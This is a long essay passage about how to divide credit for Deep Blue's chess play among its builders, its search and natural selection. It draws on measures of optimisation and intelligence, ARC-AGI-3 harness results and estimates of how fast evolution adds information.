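Shapley's method works less well for dividing the credit between builders and engine. Suppose that neither could have beaten Kasparov without the other. The method then gives each of them half the credit, even if the builders worked for twelve years or the engine had only one good move to find. If we list the chip designers, the programmers and the grandmaster advisers separately, and all were indispensable, the engine's share drops from a half to a quarter. The shares depend on how we list the contributors, and nothing about chess determines which list to use.

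### Moving the search to build time

Deep Blue searched during the game, but much of this work can be done beforehand. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much, using the searchless network that reached a rating of 2895 against people.

Researchers took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each position for a twentieth of a second. This produced about 15 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained neural networks to predict the evaluations, the largest with 270 million adjustable numbers. The program played whichever legal move the network scored highest, without generating any of the opponent's replies.

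Against other programs online, the network was rated only about 2300, although ratings from human and computer opponents are hard to compare. People often resigned in lost positions, whereas programs played on and gave the network more chances to make mistakes. The network received only the current position, so it could not detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. When several moves were winning, it sometimes switched between plans without making progress. The researchers partly corrected this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's five best moves all seemed almost certain to win, so the system still used a little search during play. In the researchers' tournament, the network was rated about 400 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it.

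Even so, moving nearly all the search to build time left a very strong player. If we credited an engine only for its search during the game, this network would deserve almost no credit and Deep Blue a great deal, although the network might well be stronger in a fast game. But Stockfish, rather than the builders, did the search at build time, on positions its human developers had never seen.

It is also unclear whether such a network works entirely without lookahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a network from Leela Chess Zero. In suitable puzzles, they could use the network's internal activity to predict with 92 per cent accuracy the move it would play two turns later. Changing the activity associated with that move's square also had an unusually large effect on the network's immediate choice. Cruz later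 found signs of information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025). Neither study examined DeepMind's searchless network, but their results show that training can produce something like a short search inside a network.

Other work has restored some of the search. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2025), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained a language model on board games and tested it with two kinds of search, one run by a separate program and one in which the model wrote out possible continuations itself. Both made it stronger, and it reached grandmaster level while examining about as many positions per move as a human grandmaster does. The same strength can evidently come from different mixtures of preparation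 and search, so we can't tell from a strong result alone how much of the work took place when the engine was built.

### Why it is wired this way, and why it moves now

The philosopher Fred Dretske offered a way to credit both the builders and the engine without dividing a fixed amount of credit between them. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguished structuring causes, which explain why a system is wired as it is, from triggering causes, which explain why it acts at a particular moment. When a room cools, the drop in temperature triggers the thermostat to turn on the heating. An electrician's work explains why the thermostat turns on the heating rather than, say, opening the garage door.

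The trigger for Be4 was the position after Kasparov's previous move. The structuring causes included the search procedure, the chips and the evaluation function. It makes little sense to ask what percentage of Be4 was due to the position and what percentage to the programmers, since the two explain different things.

The match rules let the team change the structuring causes between games by correcting the program. During a game, the operator could only enter Kasparov's moves, which triggered a search without changing how the machine worked.

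However, the distinction leaves out much of what happened between the trigger and the move. A thermostat connects temperature to heating in one simple way, and the electrician knows what it will do. Deep Blue's builders set up the procedure that connected this position to Be4, but nobody had worked out that connection until the machine computed it. We can credit the builders with the structuring causes and still credit the search with finding the move.

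Dretske also thought that learning changes the answer. When an animal learns that a sound means food, its own experience explains why the sound now makes it approach. He contrasted this with devices such as thermostats, whose designers arranged the connections for their own purposes. By this standard, the hand-set weights in Deep Blue trace back to its engineers, while those of a self-taught program such as AlphaZero trace back mainly to its training games. Deep Blue was a mixture, because its engineers raised the weights for the pawns sheltering the king before the 1997 match, after an automatic tool showed they were too low.

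### Active information

William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks went further and argued that the builders deserve credit for all of a search's success above chance. They set out a way to measure this in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009). Let b be the chance that blind search reaches a target, and s the chance that a particular program reaches it. The program's active information is

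log₂(s/b) bits.

If random moves succeed once in a million attempts and a program succeeds half the time, the program's active information is log₂(500,000), or about 18.9 bits. Dembski and Marks hold that a search can't create this information, so it must come from whoever or whatever chose the search.

Their supporting theorem, from *The Search for a Search* (2010), uses an argument about averages. Suppose a builder picks a way of playing at random from a large collection, and the average chance of success across the collection is no higher than blind search's chance, b. If a fraction f of the collection succeeds with chance s or better, the average must be at least f × s, so f can be no more than b/s. In the example, at most one way of playing in 500,000 succeeds at least half the time. Picking one of these takes at least 18.9 bits of selection, which is as much as the program gains over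 blind search.

The arithmetic is correct, and the assumption holds for some collections. One example is the collection of all possible tables that list one legal move for each chess position. Playing from a randomly chosen table is the same as playing random moves, as long as no position repeats, so good tables must be as rare as the theorem requires.

But the IBM team chose a program rather than a table, and the theorem's assumption fails for typed programs. The 10,000-bit program from the previous section could score more than 10,000 bits, measured against random moves, in 49 perfect games. Random typing would therefore produce such results far more often than random moves would. As a result, Dembski and Marks's method would credit the builders with more bits of information than they had typed.

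The computer and the programming language also contain information, since they turn a short text into good chess, and their designers deserve credit for that. But a short program can play well partly because chess follows simple rules, from which the program can calculate a huge number of consequences. Neither IBM nor the designers of programming languages put that regularity into chess.

Critics have made a similar objection to Dembski's use of these ideas against evolution. In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2007), the mathematician Olle Häggström argued that Dembski's reasoning treats every possible assignment of fitness to genomes as equally likely, although similar genomes tend to have similar fitness. Felsenstein and English replied to the later theorem in *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015), pointing out that ordinary physics may make fitness vary smoothly, which would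 give evolution an advantage over blind search without anyone having designed it. Active information can show that a search suits its problem, but not that a person made it so.

Dembski had earlier relied on the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. These theorems support giving builders some credit, because a method can do better than chance on a particular problem only if it suits that problem, and someone chose alpha-beta pruning for chess. They don't show that the builders deserve all the credit, because they apply to searches that learn an option's value only by trying it, with all assignments of values equally likely. In chess, the rules connect the values, since a position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.

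The no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to every kind of search for a good player. David Wolpert and William Macready, who proved the best-known versions, showed in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005) that when candidates play one another to produce a champion that must then face other opponents, some methods do better than others even on average over all possible problems. Building an engine through self-play is such a process.

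Even if active information did measure the builders' contribution, it would not support Hsu's claim that the credit belongs to the IBM team. If the credit for a search always belongs to whatever selected it, it passes from Deep Blue to the team. But the team found the machine through a successful search of their own, so the credit then passes to whatever produced the team, including their teachers, earlier programmers and natural selection. Dembski welcomes this regress because he thinks it leads back to an intelligent designer.

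## How should a comparison charge for resources and earlier work?

We could let the engine keep the credit for its moves and count against it everything it used, including the work that went into building it. If credit for a search always passed to whatever came before it, no player would ever get any.

*Measuring Optimization Power* already contains both kinds of charge, in the remark that Deep Blue was a one-time cost to its programmers while the program had to optimise every game afresh. Suppose an engine costs 1,000,000 units to build and 10 units to run for one game. Over n games, each game costs

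1,000,000/n + 10 units.

Suppose an engine takes a million units of resources to build and 10 units to play each game. It then uses an average of 10,010 units a game over 100 games and 11 over a million, although it plays the same chess in both cases. A rival that took no resources to build but used 110 units a game would use less in total over fewer than 10,000 games and more over more than 10,000.

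Deep Blue's cost per game was extremely high because it played so few games. If we divide Kasparov's figure of $10 million by the six games of the 1997 match, each game cost about $1.7 million, excluding electricity. Anyone can copy a modern engine for almost nothing, so millions of users share the cost of building it. Kasparov's training was also up-front work, but nobody could copy him, so we can spread it only over his own games.

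A large one-time computation may save time overall only after millions of games. Stockfish spent the equivalent of 24 years evaluating the training positions for Google DeepMind's searchless chess network. By the same method, it needs 1.75 seconds to choose among 35 legal moves, so in 24 years it could have chosen about 430 million moves, enough for one side of nearly 11 million forty-move games. Until the network has played that many games, letting Stockfish search would have used less computing time, even if training and running the network used none.

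Whether to count the cost of building an engine depends on the decision being made. Someone choosing between two existing engines can ignore it because the money is already spent, but IBM could not ignore it in 1989, before its engine was built. Someone asking which player is more intelligent isn't making a purchase, so they need another reason to count the cost or leave it out.

### Efficiency and gifts

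Yudkowsky's reason comes from his definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. He measures the optimisation in bits, and "cross-domain" means that a system can optimise in many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Deep Blue could only play chess, and Yudkowsky compared it to a bee, which builds hives but can't build dams. Kasparov could have learned to build either. If the rules had allowed it, he could also have unplugged Deep Blue, which could not have foreseen or prevented this.

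"Efficient" means that we judge the optimisation relative to either the resources used or the prior optimisation, which is the work already spent on the system. Yudkowsky offered these as alternatives, but they can rank two players in opposite orders. For example, an imaginary table that stores Deep Blue's move for every legal position would play exactly the same chess as Deep Blue. For each move, the table needs one lookup, while Deep Blue searches about 36 billion positions. If we count only the resources used during a game, the table is therefore much more intelligent. Deep Blue is far more intelligent if we count prior optimisation, because building the table would take a search of every legal position.

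A commenter on Yudkowsky's measure gave a simpler case. A fool learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far more than Einstein could, because he can think of an action that wouldn't occur to Einstein, which is logging in with that password. His advantage doesn't come from status or strength, but nobody would call him more intelligent than Einstein.

We have to count the password the fool was given, not just the resources he used, since typing it takes only a few seconds. The same applies to Deep Blue's opening book, which held moves that grandmasters had already chosen, and to the openings Kasparov had memorised from other people's games.

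A comparison shouldn't penalise every gift equally, though. Schooling is also a gift, and we don't usually think people less intelligent for having had it. It teaches skills like arithmetic, which works at every bank, while a password works at only one. The fool would lose his advantage at a different bank, so requiring a system to perform in many domains removes some of the unfairness without anyone having to track who gave what to whom. Some unfairness would remain, because someone could give the fool a million passwords.

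### Forty bits for a trillion operations

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the word "efficient", writing that it makes little sense to divide optimisation by "the resources used". He suggested a production function, which economists use to relate output to each input. For an engine, the inputs might be processor speed, memory, thinking time and features of the program. Each input's marginal product is how much the output grows when that input grows slightly and the others stay the same.

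Yudkowsky replied in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that a marginal product also divides an output by a resource, and asked whether this was really much less naive than dividing one total by another. But he agreed that his own division was crude. His example was one mind that gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion, but he thought they might not be equally well designed, and that the second had probably received more optimisation itself.

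We can check this against blind guessing. A process that tries N random candidates and keeps the best scores about log₂(N) bits, because the best of N is typically a one-in-N result. If each trial takes one operation, a trillion trials score about 40 bits and two trillion about 41. The first mind has done no better than guessing at one operation per trial, while the second has found something about 600 billion times rarer than such guessing would find with the same number of operations. The two ratios are equal only because bits are measured on a logarithmic scale and operations on a linear one.

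Hanson's approach does better on this example. For blind guessing, the first trillion operations produce 40 bits and the second trillion produce one more. A production function shows both figures, while a single ratio combines them. A production function also suits chess engines, which gain less from each doubling of speed as they get faster. Dividing an engine's rating by its computing power would mostly favour engines running on slow machines. One reader of Yudkowsky's reply similarly noted that nobody knows how the 40-bit mind would do with two trillion operations, or the 80-bit mind with one.

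Yudkowsky had other reasons for doubting that economics could supply the measure. Division works best for interchangeable resources, such as processor time. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and a writer who draws on a thousand memories for an essay can't swap one memory for another. Economists get round this by using market prices, but he objected that this leaves the valuing to hedge funds, and a society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid prices. Prices also can't help measure how intelligent a whole economy is, because the economy set them.

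He considered how a mind might value its own resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had pointed out that a well-designed AI would divide an interchangeable resource among its tasks so that moving a little from one to another gained nothing. In chess, the resource would be time on the clock. In a perfectly balanced engine, the last second of thought would have the same expected benefit in every position. The engine would spend fifteen minutes on a move like Be4 only if the extra twelve minutes were worth more there than later in the game. The value of a second would then give the engine a common unit for valuing resources.

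This is much more useful to someone designing the engine than to someone watching it. If a mind prefers two units of processor time to one unit of memory, memory may really be twice as valuable, or the mind may be using its processor poorly. An observer can't tell which without already knowing how good the mind is, and Yudkowsky wanted to find that out by observation. He also wanted to compare minds with different goals, so he couldn't just compare how satisfied each one is with the outcome.

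### What a partial ordering can rank

By the end of the reply, Yudkowsky conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some minds rank above others but many pairs can't be ranked. The natural rule is that one process ranks above another if it does at least as well with no more of any resource, and either does better or uses less of some resource. If it does better but uses more of some resource, neither ranks above the other.

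The ordering works well for two engines on one machine. Stockfish 13 beat Rebel 6 on the same hardware and could match it while examining far fewer positions. This is enough to rank the engines as players, but not to rank the projects that built them, because Stockfish's developers had used far more computing.

Deep Blue and Kasparov had the same task and the same time limits. If we count only time as a resource, Deep Blue ranks first on the 1997 result, though six games are too few to be sure. If we also count positions examined, we can't rank them, because Deep Blue scored more points but examined tens of millions of times as many positions. Kasparov's admirers could be right that he was more efficient, and IBM's could be right that Deep Blue was stronger. An exchange rate between points and positions would settle the matter only if both sides accepted it.

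The ordering ranks the programmers and their engine equally if we judge both by the match result and count all the resources and earlier work behind it. The engine's total includes its twelve years of construction and the computing it did in the games. If we credit the programmers with the win, their total includes the same construction and computing, since there would have been no win without either.

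Programmers and natural selection made different things by different criteria, so their actual products can't be used to rank them. Yudkowsky ranked human engineers first by imagining equal resources, and claimed that with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments they would far outdo biology. Nobody can hold that contest to test his prediction. The remaining pairs are no easier to rank, because each compares a builder with a player it did not build, such as the IBM team with Kasparov, and the two had different jobs.

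### Learning to play and playing well

François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, made earlier work part of the measurement itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he proposed to score how efficiently a system acquires skills. Without its weights and averages over many tasks, his formula is roughly

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the practice covered. If two players start with only the rules and reach the same strength, one after a thousand games and the other after 44 million, the first is much more intelligent by this standard.

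Deep Blue started its match with its chess knowledge already built in, and it learned nothing while it played. Chollet credits such a program's skill to its developers, because with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice, they can give a system any level of skill at one task even if it can't learn anything else. He separates the program that performs a task from the intelligent system that produced it. For Deep Blue, that system was the IBM team, which had to work out how to turn what it knew into good chess. For AlphaZero, it was mainly the training procedure, which began with little more than the rules but needed tens of millions of games. Kasparov learned chess himself, from far fewer games, and could have learned other skills instead.

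This measure handles the bank password well, because the password depends entirely on prior knowledge and involves no learning. It handles lookahead search less well. Deep Blue found Be4 in a position that its developers had never seen, but it acquired no skill in doing so, so a measure of skill acquisition doesn't count the achievement. Chollet mentioned that one might also count the computing, time and energy a system uses, but that would lower the system's score rather than give it credit for searching.

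Priors are also hard to measure. Chollet defined them through the length of the shortest program that produces a solution, and no general procedure can compute that length. People also have priors from natural selection and from childhood, and it isn't clear how many of these are relevant to chess. To get around this in practice, Chollet proposed tests that need only knowledge every human shares, such as knowing that objects persist and can be counted. Chess players share much more knowledge than this, so a fair test of Chollet's kind would have to use a game nobody has played.

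Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had taken the opposite view of earlier work. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* lists among the definitions closest to Yudkowsky's own. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives it a formula:

intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V.

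V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

The formula has no term for where an agent's ability came from. A learner, a search program and an impossibly large table score the same if they earn the same rewards, even if the table's builders did all the work. The formula also doesn't divide by the resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter thought no separate condition for limited resources was needed, because if real agents always have limits, the rewards they can earn already reflect those limits.

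Legg and Hutter used Deep Blue as an example of an agent that is superb at one complicated task but still scores very low, because it plays only chess. Their objection would disappear if the same machine did equally well at every other task. Chollet also rates Deep Blue low, but he would still not consider a machine intelligent if its developers had separately programmed every one of those skills into it.

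Their measure also relies on a length, K, that no general procedure can compute and that depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015 that, with a perverse enough choice of language, almost any computable way of behaving can get close to the top score. Even with a sensible language, the weights fall so fast that chess hardly matters. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, playing it perfectly could add no more than 2^(−1,000) to the total. Chollet's complaint also applies, because the fool could score as well as Einstein with enough passwords.

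Legg and Hutter were right to ignore a system's history if we want to know what it will achieve when we switch it on. Knowing that IBM did the hard part doesn't help someone playing against Deep Blue. But history matters a great deal if we want to predict how the system will handle a new kind of problem, because a score that came from other people's work is little evidence of how it will do on problems nobody has prepared it for.

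### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark for AI systems, follows Chollet's idea, and its results in 2026 raised the same question of which resources and earlier work to count. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to try actions to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games require only basic knowledge that people share, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, scores players by how many actions they need compared with people.

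ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model's best scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

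| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (to nearest $100) | Provider Adapter cost (to nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Better memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with reasoning effort set to none in the Provider Adapter beat the same model at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points, and cost less. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens, the units of text developers pay for.

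OpenAI had argued for such a setup that July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later also showed a large effect.

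The argument resembles the one over AlphaZero's first match, in which critics said that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things. Someone comparing companies' models needs the Standard figure, which tests them under one minimal interface and includes their skill at deciding what to write down. Someone choosing a product needs the Provider Adapter figure, which measures what a model can do with the memory its maker built for it. Neither figure isolates what belongs to Astra alone, because OpenAI built both the model and the memory features.

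Mixing the two causes errors. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, and TNW admits that its own did so, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent, which is still eight times Sol's.

ARC Prize also separates cost efficiency, which concerns the computing a system uses, from action efficiency, which concerns how much experience of a game it needs. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. Action efficiency is close to the experience term in Chollet's formula, but it covers only experience inside the game, leaving out both Astra's training and the testers' childhoods. A low number of actions is therefore good evidence that Astra can now pick up such games quickly, but poor evidence of how much earlier work that ability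 required.

Measuring the resources people use is no easier. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It notes that most of this pays for a person's time and willingness, and that the electricity equivalent of the brain's energy would cost about 0.067 cents a game. The payment is about 19,000 times the electricity figure, so a ranking of people and machines by cost could easily depend on which one we used. The same would be true of Kasparov, whose appearance fee far exceeded the cost of the power his brain used.

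ARC Prize considers efficiency part of intelligence, so its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost. The leaderboard also lists entries from a public competition with strict limits on computing. These entries come nearest to Yudkowsky's partial ordering, because a higher score is better when the budget is fixed.

The prices of commercial models can change. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that its standard rates per token were 20 per cent lower. A run with the same number of tokens would therefore appear a fifth cheaper on a chart of dollar costs, whether or not it took less computing. A day after the launch, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the new model was the first to reach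 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. That would be a gain of a tenth of a point over September's best score if the run used the Provider Adapter, and of more than 37 points if it used the Standard harness.

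## Is natural selection to the champion what the programmers are to the engine?

The IBM team and natural selection each produced a player that then had to act without its builder. Both tried variants and kept those that did better. Neither had planned for the positions that arose in May 1997, so each had to produce a player that could handle new ones. Both players also acted much faster than their builders could have. If these similarities are enough, anyone who credits the programmers with Deep Blue's moves should credit natural selection with Kasparov's.

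But the IBM team kept or dropped changes according to how well the machine played chess, and natural selection never selected people for how well they played. Chess is about 1,500 years old, or roughly 75 generations at 20 years each, and there is no evidence that strong players left more children. Selection produced a brain that can learn many things, including chess.

### Who or what built the chess player?

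Kasparov learned chess from other people and through his own work. Earlier players had tested the openings, recorded their games and written the textbooks, and he spent years studying this material. If he had grown up somewhere without chess, he would have had the same genes but no knowledge of the game.

We can compare him with both Deep Blue and AlphaZero, the program that learned by playing itself.

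| Role | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | Kasparov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made chess the aim | IBM team | DeepMind team | Kasparov, his family and teachers |
| Produced the ability to search or learn | IBM team | DeepMind team | Natural selection |
| Supplied the chess knowledge | IBM team, grandmasters and their games | Self-play | Study, practice and other people's games |
| Chose the moves | Lookahead search | Search guided by a network | Kasparov |

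The IBM team fills three of the four roles for Deep Blue, while natural selection fills only one for Kasparov. If "builder" means whatever process selected what to keep based on chess results, then culture and practice built Kasparov the chess player. Players repeat openings that win and abandon ones that lose, so opening theory improves over the centuries through a kind of selection that, unlike natural selection, uses chess results. Kasparov's practice improved his play in the same way within one lifetime.

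AlphaZero's programmers are more like natural selection, because they gave the program a way to learn and almost no knowledge of chess. But they still chose chess as the task and could check that the program was getting better at it.

### Meta level and object level

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky distinguishes an optimising process, which he calls the meta level, from its products, which he calls the object level. Before there were people, the meta level consisted of mutation, selection and recombination (the shuffling of two parents' genes in their offspring), and the object level consisted of dinosaurs, butterflies and cats. A cat is far more complicated than the process that produced it, but cats do not change how selection works. Products have changed the process only rarely, and Yudkowsky's examples are the invention of cells, DNA and sex.

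Brains complicate this picture because they are products that also optimise. A cat learns throughout its life, but its learning is lost when it dies, and animals that build things can build only a few kinds of thing. Yudkowsky therefore thinks brains had little effect as optimisers until humans began to make a wide range of things and pass on their skills through language and writing.

He calls humans "optimized optimizers", because selection worked on their brains for millions of years before those brains designed anything. Nothing had optimised selection itself, which began by accident when things started copying themselves with variations. In his view, this explains why a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design.

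The history alone can't explain the difference, since selection has worked on cacti for millions of years too. The difference comes from selection favouring brains that could find solutions within a lifetime. Yudkowsky's distinction does show, though, why a product can be a better optimiser than the process that made it, as with Kasparov's brain or a chess program that beats its author.

The distinction also reveals a flaw in the parallel. If natural selection deserved credit for whatever its products achieve, it would deserve credit for Deep Blue's win as well as for Kasparov's play, because it also produced the programmers' brains. We could then learn nothing about selection from the match, since selection would get credit for both sides.

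### How much can selection add in a generation?

The programmers could rewrite an evaluation function in a day. Biologists have tried to work out how quickly a genome can gain anything comparable through selection.

Suppose half of each generation survives to breed, and one animal in 1,024 carries a useful gene variant. Even if every carrier survives, their share of the population can at most double each generation, so the variant needs at least ten generations to spread to every animal. Raising the chance that a random animal carries it from one in 1,024 to certainty amounts to log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, or at most one bit a generation.

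In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a species in which each pair has 16 young and two survive. Selection then keeps one in eight, which is 3 bits. He put mammals at roughly one bit a generation, because selection is never perfect. All the variants under selection share that bit, because the rate applies to the whole gene pool, not to each animal.

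The geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early estimate of this kind in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of its probability of arising by chance, which is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to genomes. He found that the rate of gain is proportional to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better variant replaces an older one. He used a load of 0.199, which means selection removes about 18 per cent of each generation. Dividing the load by the natural logarithm of 2 gives about 0.29 bits a generation. He estimated that around 10⁸ bits had accumulated over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

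Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defended a similar limit he had derived in 1995. If each pair has N offspring on average, a species gains less than about log₂(N/2) bits a generation over the long term. He counted only information that shows in bodies or behaviour. For example, a species in which everyone has blue eyes is one bit ahead of one in which half have blue eyes and half have brown.

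The actual rate may be much lower than the limit. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises the number of offspring by 20 per cent. It can't plausibly appear all at once, so he divides it into ten steps of 4 bits, each with a 2 per cent advantage. Each step takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population, so the whole organ takes about 1,300, a rate of 0.03 bits a generation.

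Worden applies the limit to brains as well. If a tenth of a bit a generation went into the nervous system, 100 million generations of animals could have accumulated about 10 million bits of brain design. The human brain has grown rapidly for only about two million years, less than 1 per cent of that time. He concludes that the human brain contains very little new design and is mainly a larger version of what other primates have. If he is right, monkeys, which can't play chess, share most of the design that selection contributed to Kasparov's brain.

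### Sex, weak selection and a higher limit

The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sexual species can evolve much faster than this. In his model, a genome consists of G bits, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains about one bit a generation without recombination and on the order of √G bits with it, which would be about 10,000 for a genome of 10⁸ bits.

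The number of good bits in random genomes of G bits typically varies by something on the order of √G. Removing the half with fewer good bits therefore raises the average by a similar amount, and shuffling the survivors' genes restores much of the variation for the next round of selection.

Worden objects that fitness is nothing like a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme fails, so fitness behaves more like a product, in which a single zero makes the result zero. This objection is weaker than it looks, because MacKay's model uses only the ranking of the animals, and a product of positive numbers gives the same ranking as the sum of their logarithms. The model has a more serious problem if a variant is good in some genomes and bad in others.

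Worden also complains that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting. The complaint is partly fair, because the number of good bits is not the same as the improbability of the result. After one generation, the average genome has gained thousands of good bits, but about one random genome in five would have at least as many, so by Yudkowsky's measure the gain is only about 2 bits. But a genome whose G bits are all good scores G bits by either measure. MacKay's population takes on the order of √G generations to reach that state, so his rate is right as an average for his model.

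Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They compare the probabilities of how a population might evolve with and without selection, and measure the difference in bits. The gain in one generation can't exceed

k × N × C bits.

N is the population size, and C is the cost of selection, which measures how much fitness varies within the population. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half reproduces equally, C is one bit. The factor k is 1 for asexual species and 2 when selection affects the choice of both parents.

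N appears in the formula because each new member of the population involves a separate draw of a parent. Selection can shift the odds of each draw by C bits, so N draws can give N × C bits. The older limits allowed only C bits, no matter how large the population.

Populations come close to the higher limit only when selection on each gene is weak. If selection is so strong that only the carriers of one new variant can breed, the variant takes over in a single generation, and each bit gained requires one bit of selection. Much of that selection only speeds up the variant's spread, which leaves no extra information in the final population. Kimura's and Worden's models left out chance, which Hledík and colleagues say is why their limits were so much tighter.

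| Assumptions | Bits gained per generation |
|---|---|
| Half of each generation survives, no role for chance | At most 1 |
| Selection removes about 18 per cent of each generation | About 0.29 |
| N offspring per pair, counting only visible traits | Less than about log₂(N/2) |
| Additive fitness, recombination, genome of 10⁸ bits | Of the order of 10,000 |
| Weak selection, population 10,000, k = 2, C = 0.03 | At most 600 |

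At 600 bits a generation, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome, or 6 × 10⁸ bits, in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have undone earlier gains. Their result shows that selection could have worked much faster than one bit a generation, but not how fast it actually worked.

### What a genome can keep

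Selection also has to preserve what it has added, because copying introduces errors. Yudkowsky assumed one error per 10⁸ DNA bases in each generation and argued that every harmful mutation must eventually result in one death. He concluded that, with one bit of selection per generation, a mammal could maintain at most 10⁸ meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky later added that his own simulation did not match this figure and advised readers not to cite the calculation. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote the simulation and found that the amount a population could maintain grew in proportion to the inverse square of the error rate. Hledík and colleagues report the same relationship for large populations under weak selection. When selection is strong, it grows only in proportion to the inverse of the error rate, which is closer to Yudkowsky's original reasoning.

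*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows why counting the DNA sites at which a change would do harm can be a very poor way to estimate how much information selection has added. At least 7 per cent of the human genome consists of such sites, which would suggest about 49 megabytes. Peck and Waxman test the method on a standard model in which a population improves by single mutations until no further single change helps.

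If genes don't interact, the population reaches the best possible genome, and selection has to change about three quarters of the sites in a random starting sequence. If every site affects every other, a genome of 5 million sites stops improving after only about 17 beneficial mutations. Changing any one site would then do harm, so the counting method gives 10 million bits, even though nearly all the sequence is still random. Real genomes fall somewhere between these extremes, so it is hard to say how many bits selection put into a human brain.

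We don't need to know this for chess. If skill at chess made no difference to how many children people had, it contributed nothing to C, and selection could add no information about chess, however large the population. Even if success at chess had decided who had children, the limit of one bit per generation would have allowed at most 75 bits in 75 generations.

Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that evolved learning can partly overcome the limit on how fast information passes from the environment into the genome. Kasparov, for example, learned his openings from books, so that knowledge did not have to evolve in his genome.

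### Resources and luck

Yudkowsky credits natural selection with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. Deep Blue's development took twelve years, so selection had more than 300 million times as long. His number of experiments may be too high, since Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a very rough estimate of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures in the history of life.

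If 10⁴⁴ experiments were independent random guesses, the best of them would yield only about log₂(10⁴⁴), or 146 bits, a tiny fraction of Kimura's 10⁸ bits. Selection could accumulate so much more only because each generation started from what earlier ones had kept.

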